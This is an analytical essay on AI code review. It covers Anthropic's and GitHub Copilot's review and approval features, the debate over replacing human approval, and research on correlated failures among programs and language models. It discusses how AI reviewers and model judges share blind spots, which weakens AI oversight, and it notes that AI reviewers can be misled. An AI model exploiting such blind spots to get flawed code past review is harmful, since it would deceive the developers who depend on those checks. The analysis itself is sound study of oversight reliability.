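In March 2026 Anthropic began offering customers Code Review, a service it had used internally for months. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) explains that several agents search a pull request for bugs in parallel, check each one to filter out false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. Code Review cannot approve a change, a decision Anthropic leaves to a human.

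The service reads nearly every pull request at the company. Its findings depend heavily on the size of the change:

- Of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, 84 percent had findings, with an average of 7.5 issues.
- Of those with fewer than 50 changed lines, 31 percent had findings, with an average of 0.5 issues.

Before Anthropic introduced the service, 16 percent of its pull requests received substantive review comments, and afterwards 54 percent did. Anthropic presents this as an improvement, and it may be one, but the company doesn't define "substantive", and the second figure seems to include the AI reviewer's own comments. A reviewer that comments often will raise the percentage even if many of its comments are unimportant.

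Engineers marked less than 1 percent of the findings as incorrect. This is the closest figure Anthropic gives to a false-alarm rate, but the true rate is probably higher because a busy engineer may ignore a wrong comment without marking it. Anthropic also doesn't say how many findings led to a change in the code. On public GitHub, developers who replied to CodeRabbit's comments rejected more than half of them, according to Lin and colleagues. Anthropic's verification step could explain some of the gap, but the CodeRabbit figure covers only comments that got a reply, and developers may be more likely to reply when they disagree.

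The review service flagged a one-line change that would have broken the login checks for one of Anthropic's services. Changes of this kind usually get quick approval, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught the problem. In TrueNAS, an open-source storage system, the review service found an older bug next to the code under review that was silently erasing encryption keys from a cache. Anthropic chose these two examples, so they don't show how often the service catches such bugs.

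The best available figure for missed bugs comes from Anthropic, which examined the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its public chat service. It found that a Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of them before release. That is a substantial gain, because all of these bugs had escaped whatever checks existed at the time, but the reviewer would still have missed about two thirds of them.

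This test is weaker evidence about closed loops than it seems. Anthropic attributes the faulty code to its engineers and says that Claude now catches mistakes they missed, so the test mostly measured how well an AI reviews human work. Claude may do worse at reviewing its own code. Anthropic also doesn't report how many bugs there were or how many false alarms the reviewer raised. The false alarms matter because a reviewer that objected to everything would catch every bug.

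### A bug that passed every check

Anthropic has described in unusual detail one defect that reached users. Claude Code normally keeps a record of the model's earlier reasoning, so the model has access to its reasons for each edit. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic released a change to make it cheaper to resume a session after more than an hour's break. Claude Code was supposed to discard the old reasoning once, when the user came back, but a bug made it discard reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Users complained that Claude had become forgetful and repetitive, and Anthropic believes the bug also used up their usage allowances faster.

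Anthropic acknowledges in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the change had passed "multiple human and automated code reviews", several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. The company needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments hid the problem. It released a fix on April 10, fifteen days after the bug appeared. Anthropic credits users' reports and reproducible examples with making the diagnosis possible.

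Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude wrote the faulty change, so this may not have been a closed loop. But all the checkers, including the humans, missed the bug. It arose from the interaction between Claude Code's handling of past messages, Anthropic's API and the model's extended reasoning. Any reviewer, human or model, who saw only part of that code would have struggled to catch it. Bacchelli and Bird had explained missed defects at Microsoft in much the same way.

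Anthropic later reran Code Review on the faulty pull requests with access to the other repositories it needed. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic doesn't report whether Opus 4.7 would have found it without that access. The test involved only one bug, which Anthropic already knew about, but the result suggests that a second reviewer adds little if it sees only the same part of the code as the first, even if it is a different model.

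A second fault from the same weeks passed a different kind of check. On April 16, after several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, Anthropic added an instruction for Claude to keep its answers short. Broader tests then showed a 3 percent drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

In response, Anthropic is giving its AI reviewer access to more repositories. It also plans to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code, and to release changes to a few users at a time when they might make the model less capable. The last two measures could limit the damage from a bug that every reviewer has missed.

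## GitHub's decision to let an AI approval count toward merging

Anthropic leaves the approval of a change to a human. GitHub did not let Copilot's reviews count as approvals until September 2026, when it gave customers the option to count Copilot's approval toward merging, just as they would a colleague's. OpenAI's team had to build its own system of agent reviewers, but any paying Copilot customer can now get something similar by changing a few settings.

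### Required approvals

A reviewer on GitHub can choose "Comment" to give feedback, "Request changes" to object, or "Approve". A repository's administrators can require a certain number of approvals before anyone can merge a pull request. They can also apply this rule to particular files. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) gives the example of a company that wants two approvals from its security team for any change to its login code.

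GitHub's 2025 article *Code review in the age of AI* traces required approval to the first pull requests in 2008, when the merge button stayed inactive until at least one other developer had approved. The rule can't make the other developer read the code. At the pottery studio, a colleague could approve the calendar button after a ten-second glance. But the developer can't release the calendar button alone, and there is a record of who approved it.

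Copilot's reviews previously did not count toward the approvals required for merging. In July 2026, according to GitHub's user guide at the time, Copilot still always left a "Comment" review, so a pull request that needed one approval still needed it after Copilot had found no problems in the code.

### Four changes in ten weeks

On July 20, GitHub released Code Quality, a tool for finding weaknesses in code. Turning it on also made Copilot review every pull request to the main branch. Users said that adding a reviewer should be their choice, and in August GitHub turned off the automatic reviews (GitHub, 2026).

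The first of the four changes widened what Copilot could review. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), a notice of August 27, announced that automatic reviews would extend to pull requests from bots, which previously had no licensed user to bill. An organisation can now agree to pay for these reviews directly. Pull requests from Copilot's cloud agent, which takes a task and opens a pull request by itself, used to get only a limited automatic review and now get a full one. GitHub also dropped a size limit of 300 files or 20,000 lines. Nobody can read 20,000 lines attentively in an afternoon, so Copilot may well be the only reviewer that reads all of a change that large. But GitHub's *Application card*, a document on the uses and limits of its agents, warns that Copilot may miss problems, especially in large or complex changes.

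Five days later, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced two changes. Every Copilot review now includes an approval assessment, which states whether Copilot considers the pull request ready to approve. This assessment doesn't affect merging. If administrators allow it, Copilot can also submit a formal approval, which counts toward the number of approvals required to merge.

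On September 11, Copilot began resolving its own comments. When a developer or an agent pushes a correction, Copilot reviews the code again and marks the comment as resolved if it judges that the correction addresses the problem. GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026) presents this as a way to save developers from tidying up old discussions, and it probably does. But the change also removes an occasion for a person to check the correction. Researchers also lose evidence of whether AI comments are useful, which Cynthia and colleagues had judged by whether people marked discussions as resolved.

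The same update let Copilot run builds, tests and short scripts during a review. This is an improvement, but it won't help catch the studio's missing ownership check unless Copilot logs in as one customer and requests another's booking.

The last change was to the models. Copilot offers a cheaper "Lite" review and a more thorough default, "Balanced". Since September, several agents have worked together on each Lite review. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), a notice of November 6, Balanced reviews now use three reviewer models, and another model combines their findings. Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* reports that GitHub rebuilt both tiers again at the end of November and added a third, "Max", for high-stakes changes.

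### One product in every role

With the right settings, Copilot can take part in nearly every step between a request and a merge.

| Step | What the customer does | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot writes the change | Gives the cloud agent a task | A person or another product writes it |
| The project's tests run | Lets them run on Copilot's changes without human approval | A person has to start them |
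| Copilot reviews the change | Turns on automatic review | Someone has to request the review |
| Copilot corrects the faults it found | Clicks "Fix with Copilot" on a comment | Someone else makes the correction |
| Copilot approves the change | Turns on Copilot approvals | Copilot's opinion doesn't count |

In March, GitHub added an option to run tests on Copilot's code without a person's approval. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) acknowledges that this is a security risk because the scripts that run the tests may have access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub's application card also mentions an "agent merge" option in Copilot's desktop app, so a person may not have to merge the code either.

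It is unclear whether Copilot may approve pull requests written by its cloud agent. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* warns that if you approve a pull request you asked Copilot to write, your approval doesn't count, and "another reviewer" must approve it. This is sensible, since you are in effect the author. But the page doesn't specify that the other reviewer must be a person, and neither GitHub's overview of Copilot review nor its user guide addresses the question. If Copilot may approve such a pull request, a repository that requires one approval would accept Copilot's approval of Copilot's code but not the approval of the person who requested it.

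The doubt doesn't arise when Copilot writes code on a developer's own computer, because the developer opens the pull request under their own name and GitHub treats it like any other. If Copilot's approvals are turned on, its approval can satisfy the rule, and the developer can merge. The same product has written, reviewed and approved the code, and the only person involved is the developer who wanted it merged. This would not meet the two-person requirement at SLSA's highest level.

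Cursor's makers evidently consider it normal for a product to approve its own work. In the company forum thread *Approval Agent won't approve Cloud Agent-created PRs*, Reid_Greer complained that Cursor's Approval Agent would not approve pull requests from Cursor's own cloud agent, even though Cursor's bug checker had passed them. Cursor's team treated this behavior as a fault and changed the product so that it would approve such pull requests.

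### The limits on Copilot's approval

Copilot approvals are off by default, and in late October GitHub still classed them as a public preview. Three levels of administrator control them. An enterprise, which may contain many organisations, can keep approvals off everywhere or let each organisation decide. An organisation can turn them on or off for all its repositories, turn them on only for selected ones, or let each repository's administrators decide. Those administrators can then restrict Copilot's approval to certain file paths. The studio, for instance, could let Copilot approve changes to its help pages but require a human to approve changes to the payment code.

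A new commit cancels Copilot's approval, as it would a human's. Without this rule, an agent could get approval for a harmless change and then add unreviewed code before the merge. Someone can ask Copilot for another review, but GitHub warns that it may repeat comments that developers have already dismissed. Since November, later reviews have also hidden findings unrelated to the latest edits. This should reduce clutter, but it could also hide a real defect that Copilot found only on its second reading.

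A repository can also require a second approval, which somebody other than Copilot has to provide. A rule that requires approval from a named team should have a similar effect, since Copilot presumably isn't on the team.

Copilot doesn't review some files at all. According to GitHub's overview, it skips log files, one type of image, and "dependency management files" such as package.json, where a JavaScript project records the packages it uses. When the studio's developer added the calendar package, Copilot would have reviewed the code that used it but skipped the line in package.json that named it. The review lists the skipped files, so a person could check them. The overview doesn't state whether Copilot can still approve a pull request that contains such a file. To be safe, an administrator can exclude dependency files from the paths that Copilot may approve.

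Customers can't choose the reviewing models. GitHub says that switching models would probably make the reviews less reliable. This is plausible, since GitHub has tuned the product around a particular mix of models. But a team that wants cross-model review can't ensure it. The notice of November 6 doesn't name the three reviewer models, and one of them could be the model that wrote the code.

### How often the approvals are right

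GitHub's announcement, overview and user guide for Copilot approvals give no accuracy figures. The most useful figure would be the share of changes Copilot approved that later turned out to contain a serious defect, compared with the same share for changes humans approved.

In GitHub's experiments, using several agents for Lite reviews increased the average number of addressed comments per review by 47 percent for high-severity problems, 31 percent for medium and 11 percent for low, and cut the cost by about 8 percent. It is encouraging that the largest gain was for the most serious problems, but GitHub reports only relative increases, without a baseline. If one review in ten used to produce a high-severity comment that somebody acted on, a 47 percent rise would mean about one and a half in ten. The figures also don't cover defects that Copilot didn't comment on, and Copilot wrongly approves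 a change when it fails to raise a decisive objection.

GitHub gives customers more data about their own repositories, but that data has the same gap. GitHub's *Copilot-reviewed pull request merge metrics now in the usage metrics API* (2026) offers the number of merged pull requests that Copilot reviewed and their median time to merge. GitHub's *Copilot code review comment types now in usage metrics API* (2026) adds the number of suggestions of each type that developers applied. GitHub added an "addressed rate" in November. All of these metrics could improve while Copilot approved more and more faulty code.

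GitHub tests its models before using them. Its application card describes benchmarks, comparisons with existing models and a review board that decides whether to release them. The only benchmark it names is SWE-bench, which tests whether an agent can fix reported problems in real projects. It doesn't test whether an agent can notice problems that nobody has reported, which a reviewer has to do.

In November, GitHub began letting users report an approval assessment they disagree with. This could eventually give GitHub some data on mistaken approvals, although users will mostly report the mistakes they notice. A company could get better data by following its own merged changes for a month or two, as Takerngsaksiri and colleagues did on public GitHub. It could then compare the later fixes for changes that Copilot approved with those for similar changes that people approved. The comparison would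 need some care because Copilot would probably get the easier changes.

### The case for ending human inspection

*The End of Code Review*, which Martin Monperrus of KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm published in June 2026, makes the fullest argument for going further than GitHub has. Among other things, Monperrus asked platforms such as GitHub to let agent reviewers approve changes or block a merge. Within three months, GitHub had granted the power to approve. The paper reports no new experiment and draws on earlier studies to support three claims.

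1. Agents can serve every goal of code review more cheaply than people can, and on more code. They can search for defects, enforce a project's style, and write explanations that spread knowledge through the team.
2. Having AI write the code while humans must review it is a dead end, because people can't keep up and their approvals become rubber stamps.
3. The costs of mandatory human review now exceed its benefits for routine changes. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 percent of their working hours on review, and authors often wait more than a day for a response.

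The second claim is the most persuasive. The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that agents there produce more code than employees could read properly, and requiring approval doesn't give them more time to read it. The first has some support from Bacchelli and Bird's finding that human reviewers mostly comment on things other than defects. Monperrus also cites work in which models' comments were about as good as those of trained reviewers, but Zhong and colleagues found that developers adopted AI reviewers' proposals far less often than human ones. The third claim depends on the first, since human review is only a waste if the agents catch nearly everything that people would.

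Current AI review products can give different results for the same code, so Monperrus's description of agent reviews as deterministic is wrong for them. According to GitHub's application card, its evaluations repeat each test several times because the models' output varies.

Monperrus's proposal is less extreme than its title, because it would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architectural choices and regulated code for which a named person must be legally responsible. Everything else, including ordinary features, bug fixes and dependency updates, would need only an agent's approval.

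On missed defects, the paper concedes that a human who is unsure will usually admit it, while a model may silently approve. It proposes training reviewers to report their uncertainty honestly and to abstain when they don't know. It also proposes running several independent agents, possibly on different models, and merging only if all of them agree.

The second remedy helps only if the agents make different mistakes, because three reviewers with the same blind spot will miss the same flaws. Requiring unanimity also makes it harder to merge sound changes. If each reviewer wrongly objects to one sound change in ten, independently of the others, about 27 percent of sound changes will meet at least one objection.

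Copilot's Balanced review resembles this proposal but may lack its main safeguard, Monperrus's rule that a single objection is enough to stop a merge. In Copilot, another model combines the three sets of findings, and GitHub doesn't explain in its notice what happens when only one reviewer objects. If the combining model drops such findings to avoid false alarms, it will sometimes discard a valid objection that the other reviewers missed, and catching those is the reason to use more than one model.

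The paper's reply on correlated blind spots is weaker. Monperrus accepts that when one family of models both writes and reviews code, the reviewer may overlook the weaknesses that the writer tends to produce, and suggests using frontier models that specialise in security for the security approval. A specialist may well find more vulnerabilities overall, but it could keep some of the writer's blind spots if both started from the same underlying model. Security is also only part of the problem. The fix that Newman and colleagues heard about, which broke how people viewed their mail, introduced an ordinary bug.

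GitHub was more optimistic in its 2025 article, asserting without data that language models are particularly good at catching the sorts of mistakes that language models make. Both views could be partly right, since a model might easily spot a forgotten check in another model's code and still misunderstand what the customer wanted in the same way. Only experiments on particular models and kinds of fault can settle how much the models' errors overlap.

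Monperrus also concedes that people can deliberately mislead AI reviewers and that no defence fully solves the problem.

### The case for a person who owns the merge

GitHub made the opposing case a year before it introduced Copilot approvals. In the subtitle of a 2025 article, it promised that developers "will always own the merge button", and in the article it held the developer who presses that button accountable for AI-written code. It described the pull request as a social contract under which nothing ships until a person is willing to own it. GitHub expected AI to handle typos, familiar bugs and inconsistent names, while people would weigh design trade-offs, teach junior colleagues and decide whether to build a feature at all.

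Strictly speaking, GitHub has not broken that promise. A developer can still press the button after Copilot approves, and is still accountable for doing so. But an administrator can now remove the older condition, dating from 2008, that another developer has to agree first. In October, GitHub still advised readers to supplement Copilot's feedback with a human review, on the same page that explained how Copilot's approval can satisfy the merge rule. A staff guide from the UK's Ministry of Justice similarly lists human code review and responsibility for code quality among the things that Copilot does not replace.

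The engineer Addy Osmani (2026), in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, argues that a team should use AI for a first review but have a human sign off. Osmani cites high rates of security flaws in AI-written code, and wants a human to review any change that touches logins, payments, secrets or input from untrusted sources. Osmani also argues that human review would matter even if the code were perfect when it shipped, because software fails later and an engineer has to repair it. If nobody on the team ever understood the code, that engineer must first learn how it works.

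Osmani also recounts that the maintainers of the OCaml programming language rejected a 13,000-line AI-generated pull request. The code wasn't necessarily bad, but nobody had time to review it. Osmani takes this as a reason to keep changes small. Monperrus could fairly cite it as a case where requiring human review meant losing code that might have been good.

### Detection and accountability

Much of this argument conflates who finds more faults with who is responsible for the faults that get through. The first can be measured. If changes that Copilot approved needed fewer repairs than comparable changes that people approved, the case for human review as a way to find faults would be seriously weakened, at least for changes of that kind. Osmani's figures on security flaws would matter less as models improved.

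No such result would settle who is accountable. Suppose the studio turns on Copilot approvals, Copilot approves the calendar button, and customers begin to see each other's bookings. The developer who merged the change is responsible by GitHub's own principle. The administrator who turned on approvals may have done so months earlier and never seen the change. Under the old rule, a colleague would have shared the responsibility, but Alami and colleagues found that engineers did not feel a model took on responsibility in the same way. This leaves the developer solely answerable for the code, even though Copilot's approval gave them a reason not to read it closely.

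Monperrus acknowledges that legal and organisational rules assume a named human decision-maker, and that an automated approval leaves a gap in accountability when a change causes harm. The paper argues that ethical scrutiny belongs in setting requirements and in monitoring after release, not in pull requests. This is reasonable for questions like whether the studio should collect customers' addresses at all, but it works less well for the faulty lookup. The studio's requirements never allowed customers to see each other's bookings, and monitoring would reveal the leak only after it had happened.

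Defenders of human approval face the problem that a colleague who approves a change without reading it is formally accountable but has prevented nothing. When there is too much to read, the main effect of the rule may be to decide in advance whom to blame. If a company wants approval to mean more than that, it has to give reviewers enough time to understand each change, which in practice means asking for fewer approvals.

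Both sides would accept AI approval for some changes, since Monperrus keeps humans for high-risk code and Osmani lets AI do the first reading of everything. They disagree about the default, and either policy needs a reliable way to identify risky changes. GitHub's file-path rules are a crude way to do this. The studio might sensibly require human approval for its login and payment files and let Copilot approve the rest. That would include the calendar button, because a calendar file doesn't seem sensitive, and the button's faulty lookup would expose every customer's bookings. A better rule would require human approval for any change that affects who can see personal data, wherever the code is, but a person or a model would first have to recognise those changes.

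## Why independently written programs fail on the same inputs

Monperrus wants several independent agents to agree before a change merges, and Copilot's Balanced review combines the findings of three models. Both arrangements assume that one reviewer will catch what another misses. N-version programming, which Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen of UCLA developed in the 1970s, relies on a similar assumption. Several teams separately write the same program from one specification. All the versions run on every input, and the system uses the majority answer. As long as the teams make different mistakes, the majority outvotes any version that is wrong.

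By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 controlled its wing flaps with two separately written programs, and Swedish railway signals around Gothenburg turned red if two programs disagreed. The mathematical case for such systems was that the versions would fail independently, so two programs that each failed on one input in a thousand would both fail on only one in a million.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

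*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) was the first rigorous test of the assumption that independently written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program read radar points, checked 15 mostly geometric conditions (such as whether the points fit inside a circle of a given size) and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

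The students could consult any reference books but not each other. Each received 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs, and each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used different tests for each program because using the same tests might have removed the same faults from all of them.

They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Each program produced 241 outputs per input, and a single wrong one counted as a failure. The programs were still very good. Six never failed, and even the worst, with 9,656 failures, was right on more than 99 percent of the inputs. The average was about 700 failures per program.

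To test for independence, Knight and Leveson used each program's failure rate, p, to work out how often two or more should fail on the same input:

P(no program fails) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(no program fails) − P(exactly one fails)

If the programs failed independently, the observed failure rates would lead us to expect more than one program to fail on about 126 inputs in a million. The actual number was 1,255. The difference is about 100 standard deviations (z = 100.51), and a z of 2.33 is enough to reject independence at the 99 percent level.

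More than half of the 1,255 inputs caused at least three programs to fail, and two inputs caused eight to fail. Programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of those as well. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably never have failed on the same input.

Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in pure mathematics but can fail when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. That mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

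About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everybody, and that compilers and tests may remove one-off mistakes but leave shared ones behind. If so, because AI review often comes after the tests, the defects that reach the reviewer would disproportionately be the kind that others also miss.

Voting still helped a great deal. When Knight and Leveson combined the programs in threes, the average failure rate fell from about 700 per million to 40. It would have been about 1 if the programs had failed independently. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that reliability varied widely around these averages, and that some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

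### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticized the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

The main complaint was that the students had worked too casually for the experiment to count as N-version programming. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have eliminated most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the method in Avizienis's own earlier papers, and that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. A stricter process might still have reduced the shared failures, but nobody had run a controlled experiment to test this.

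The critics also cited a later UCLA study of six programs in six languages. Among 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument. Different faults can cause failures on the same input, and in their experiment some joint failures came from faults in apparently unrelated parts of the programs. The UCLA study counted similar faults but did not test whether the failures were independent. Its 64-page specification also dictated many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

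Joseph objected to counting a trio of programs as having failed whenever two of them were wrong, because the voter can still detect an error if their wrong answers differ. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. Who is right depends on whether it is safe to stop. A train can wait at a red signal, and a pull request can usually wait until somebody looks into the reviewers' disagreement.

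The experiment was limited because the programs were short (none was much over 1,000 lines) and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson accepted that their result might not extend to other programs. But a NASA-led team that included Kelly collected similar data on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence. Knight and Leveson concluded only that calculations which assumed independence could make N-version programming look far more reliable than it was, not that it was useless.

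### The arithmetic of two checkers

An N-version system goes wrong when most of its programs do. Code review can be more forgiving, because if any reviewer's objection can stop a merge, a defect gets through only when all of them miss it. Suppose two checkers miss a defect with probabilities q₁ and q₂, and the correlation between their misses is r. Then:

P(both miss) = q₁q₂ + r√(q₁(1 − q₁)q₂(1 − q₂))

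The first term is the answer for independent checkers, and the second is the penalty for correlation. If each checker misses 20 percent of defects, the results are:

| Correlation, r | Both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second checker catches 80 percent of all defects but only 40 percent of those the first missed. A company that tested its two reviewers separately would therefore measure each accurately but badly overestimate how many defects they catch together.

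Correlation increases the number of shared misses by an even larger factor when the checkers are good. If two checkers each miss one defect in a thousand and their misses have a correlation of 0.1, both will miss about 101 defects in a million, about a hundred times as many as if they were independent. The correlation was about 0.59 for the Virginia and Irvine programs that failed together 323 times.

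### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that we should expect correlated failures even in programs written by people who never spoke to each other. They treated each program as a random draw from all the programs that people might write for a given specification. Each input then has a difficulty, the proportion of those programs that would fail on it.

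The same reasoning applies to reviewers. Suppose the pottery studio's faulty changes come in two equally common types, time-zone errors and missing ownership checks. Reviewers of one kind always catch time-zone errors, but each has a 40 percent chance of overlooking a missing ownership check. Each therefore overlooks 20 percent of all faults.

If two such reviewers work separately, they never both miss a time-zone error, but they both overlook a missing ownership check with probability 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent. Averaged over the two types, they both miss 8 percent of the faults, twice the 4 percent obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates. This happens even though neither reviewer copied the other. If one has missed a fault, it must be a missing ownership check, which the other is more likely to miss than the average fault.

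Eckhardt and Lee showed that, in general, the chance of a joint failure equals the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. Here both terms are 4 percent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is very unlikely for any real task.

The effect can be extreme when most inputs are easy. In an invented example by Littlewood and colleagues, 99 percent of inputs cause no trouble and a few are hard. A single program fails 0.58 percent of the time, and two separately written programs fail together 0.37 percent of the time. Adding the second program therefore removes only about a third of the failures, when it would remove more than 99 percent if the programs failed independently.

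Adding more programs may not solve the problem. Under one plausible assumption about how difficulty varies across inputs, Eckhardt and Lee found that it would take 17 programs to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five if failures were independent. On inputs where more than half of all programs would fail, adding programs to the vote makes a wrong answer more likely.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to programs written by different methods, for which different inputs may be hard. Suppose the studio replaces its second reviewer with a different kind that overlooks 30 percent of time-zone errors but only 10 percent of missing ownership checks.

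| Pair of reviewers | Both miss a time-zone error | Both miss a missing ownership check | Both miss, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the first kind | 0 × 0 = 0% | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% | 8% |
| One of each kind | 0 × 0.3 = 0% | 0.4 × 0.1 = 4% | 2% |

The new reviewer also misses 20 percent of faults, but the pair now misses only 2 percent, less than the 4 percent expected if their misses were independent. This is possible in Littlewood and Miller's model because the covariance between the two sets of difficulties replaces the variance, and a covariance can be negative.

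A second model has to be good at tasks that are hard for the first, and being different doesn't guarantee that. An overall accuracy score doesn't show it either. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone could measure this kind of difficulty in practice, because it would take many independently written programs. This is less of an obstacle with language models, because a developer can run two models dozens of times on the same set of known defects and see which defects each model tends to miss.

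### The experiment repeated with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave Knight and Leveson's original specification to five coding products (including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor) that ran 23 models between them. Each combination of product and model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200-test screening and were then tested on a million random inputs.

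Two or more of the agents' programs failed on 429 of the inputs, nearly four times the roughly 115 expected if failures were independent. For the students, the ratio was ten to one. This ratio ignores how many programs failed on each input, so the lower figure does not show that the agents were more independent. When Ron and colleagues combined the agents' programs in threes and had them vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. That is a reduction by a factor of only three, compared with about 17 for the students.

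Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 never failed, and the rest failed on an average of about 416 of the 429 inputs. One would expect these totals if 18 of the 48 programs failed on almost exactly the same inputs, so that any trio with two of them voted for a wrong result or reached no majority. Programs written with different products and in different programming languages also failed on the same inputs, so a team could not have avoided these shared failures just by using Codex for one version and Claude Code for another.

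Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. It is useful on average, and more than two thirds of the trios of programs were flawless. But a team that built one trio would have no easy way to know whether that trio was flawless.

The study traces most of the errors to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson, who used the same specification, believed that none of their students' shared faults came from ambiguity. If Ron and colleagues are right, the agents may have based some of the 18 programs on a reasonable reading that differed from the one in the reference program. Those errors would be more excusable, but the programs would still be wrong for a customer who wanted the other reading.

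*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered far more tasks. The study used three styles of prompt to have twelve models write programs in five languages for 224 contest-style problems. A program counted as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test.

Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. The researchers calculated the gain voting would have produced if the programs had failed independently. Groups of three achieved 43 percent of that gain and groups of five 44 percent. When one model wrote all the programs in a group, the figure fell below 30 percent. The choice of models mattered much more than the choice of language or prompt. The researchers also read the faulty code and found that programs with different patterns of failure often had the same underlying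 fault.

This is the best evidence here that model diversity helps with code, but also that it provides less than half the benefit that fully independent errors would. But the problems were small, self-contained and precisely specified. Ordinary requests such as "add a calendar button" leave much more to interpretation, which might make shared mistakes more common.

### Models that choose the same wrong answer

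The largest studies of correlated errors use multiple-choice questions, because these are easy to mark and public leaderboards already hold millions of answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 350 models. It counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
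|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Random guessing is a weak baseline because good exam questions have tempting wrong answers. Two people who know a little about a subject would also agree more often than chance. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others. Without a human comparison, the figures don't show that models are unusually alike.

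Models from the same company agreed on their errors more often than models from different companies, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM, after allowing for accuracy and other characteristics. Overall, agreement exceeded chance by nearly 30 points on both leaderboards, so switching vendors removes only a little of the agreement. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong answer more than 99.8 percent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

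*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a different measure, which corrects for accuracy. Two good models will agree on most questions just because both are right. If each gets 80 percent of four-option questions right and they err independently, they will agree about 65 percent of the time. If they actually agree 80 percent of the time, that is about 15 points more than expected, out of a possible 35 or so, which gives a similarity score of about 0.42. A score of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent models with the same accuracy would, and 1 means they always agree. The full version also accounts for how confident each model is in each option.

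Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge whether other models' written answers were right, without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, the largest Qwen2.5 model in the study marked 71 percent of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 10 points higher on the multiple-choice version of the test.

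Kim and colleagues found a related problem when they used one model's answers to mark another's. The marker overestimated models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and underestimated stronger ones, because it rejected correct answers that differed from its own. This is closer to code review than the raw agreement figures are, because a reviewer that would have made the same mistake as the writer is unlikely to catch it.

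Goel and colleagues also found that among 130 models on a public leaderboard, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Today's models are far more capable than any of those, and the trend may not have continued at the same rate. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) still found similar errors. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. If 15 models were each right 80 percent of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right more than 99 percent of the time.

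For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but the votes could not show which one. Code review has an advantage because a developer can often test a lone objection, if the system hasn't discarded it.

### Possible causes of shared model errors

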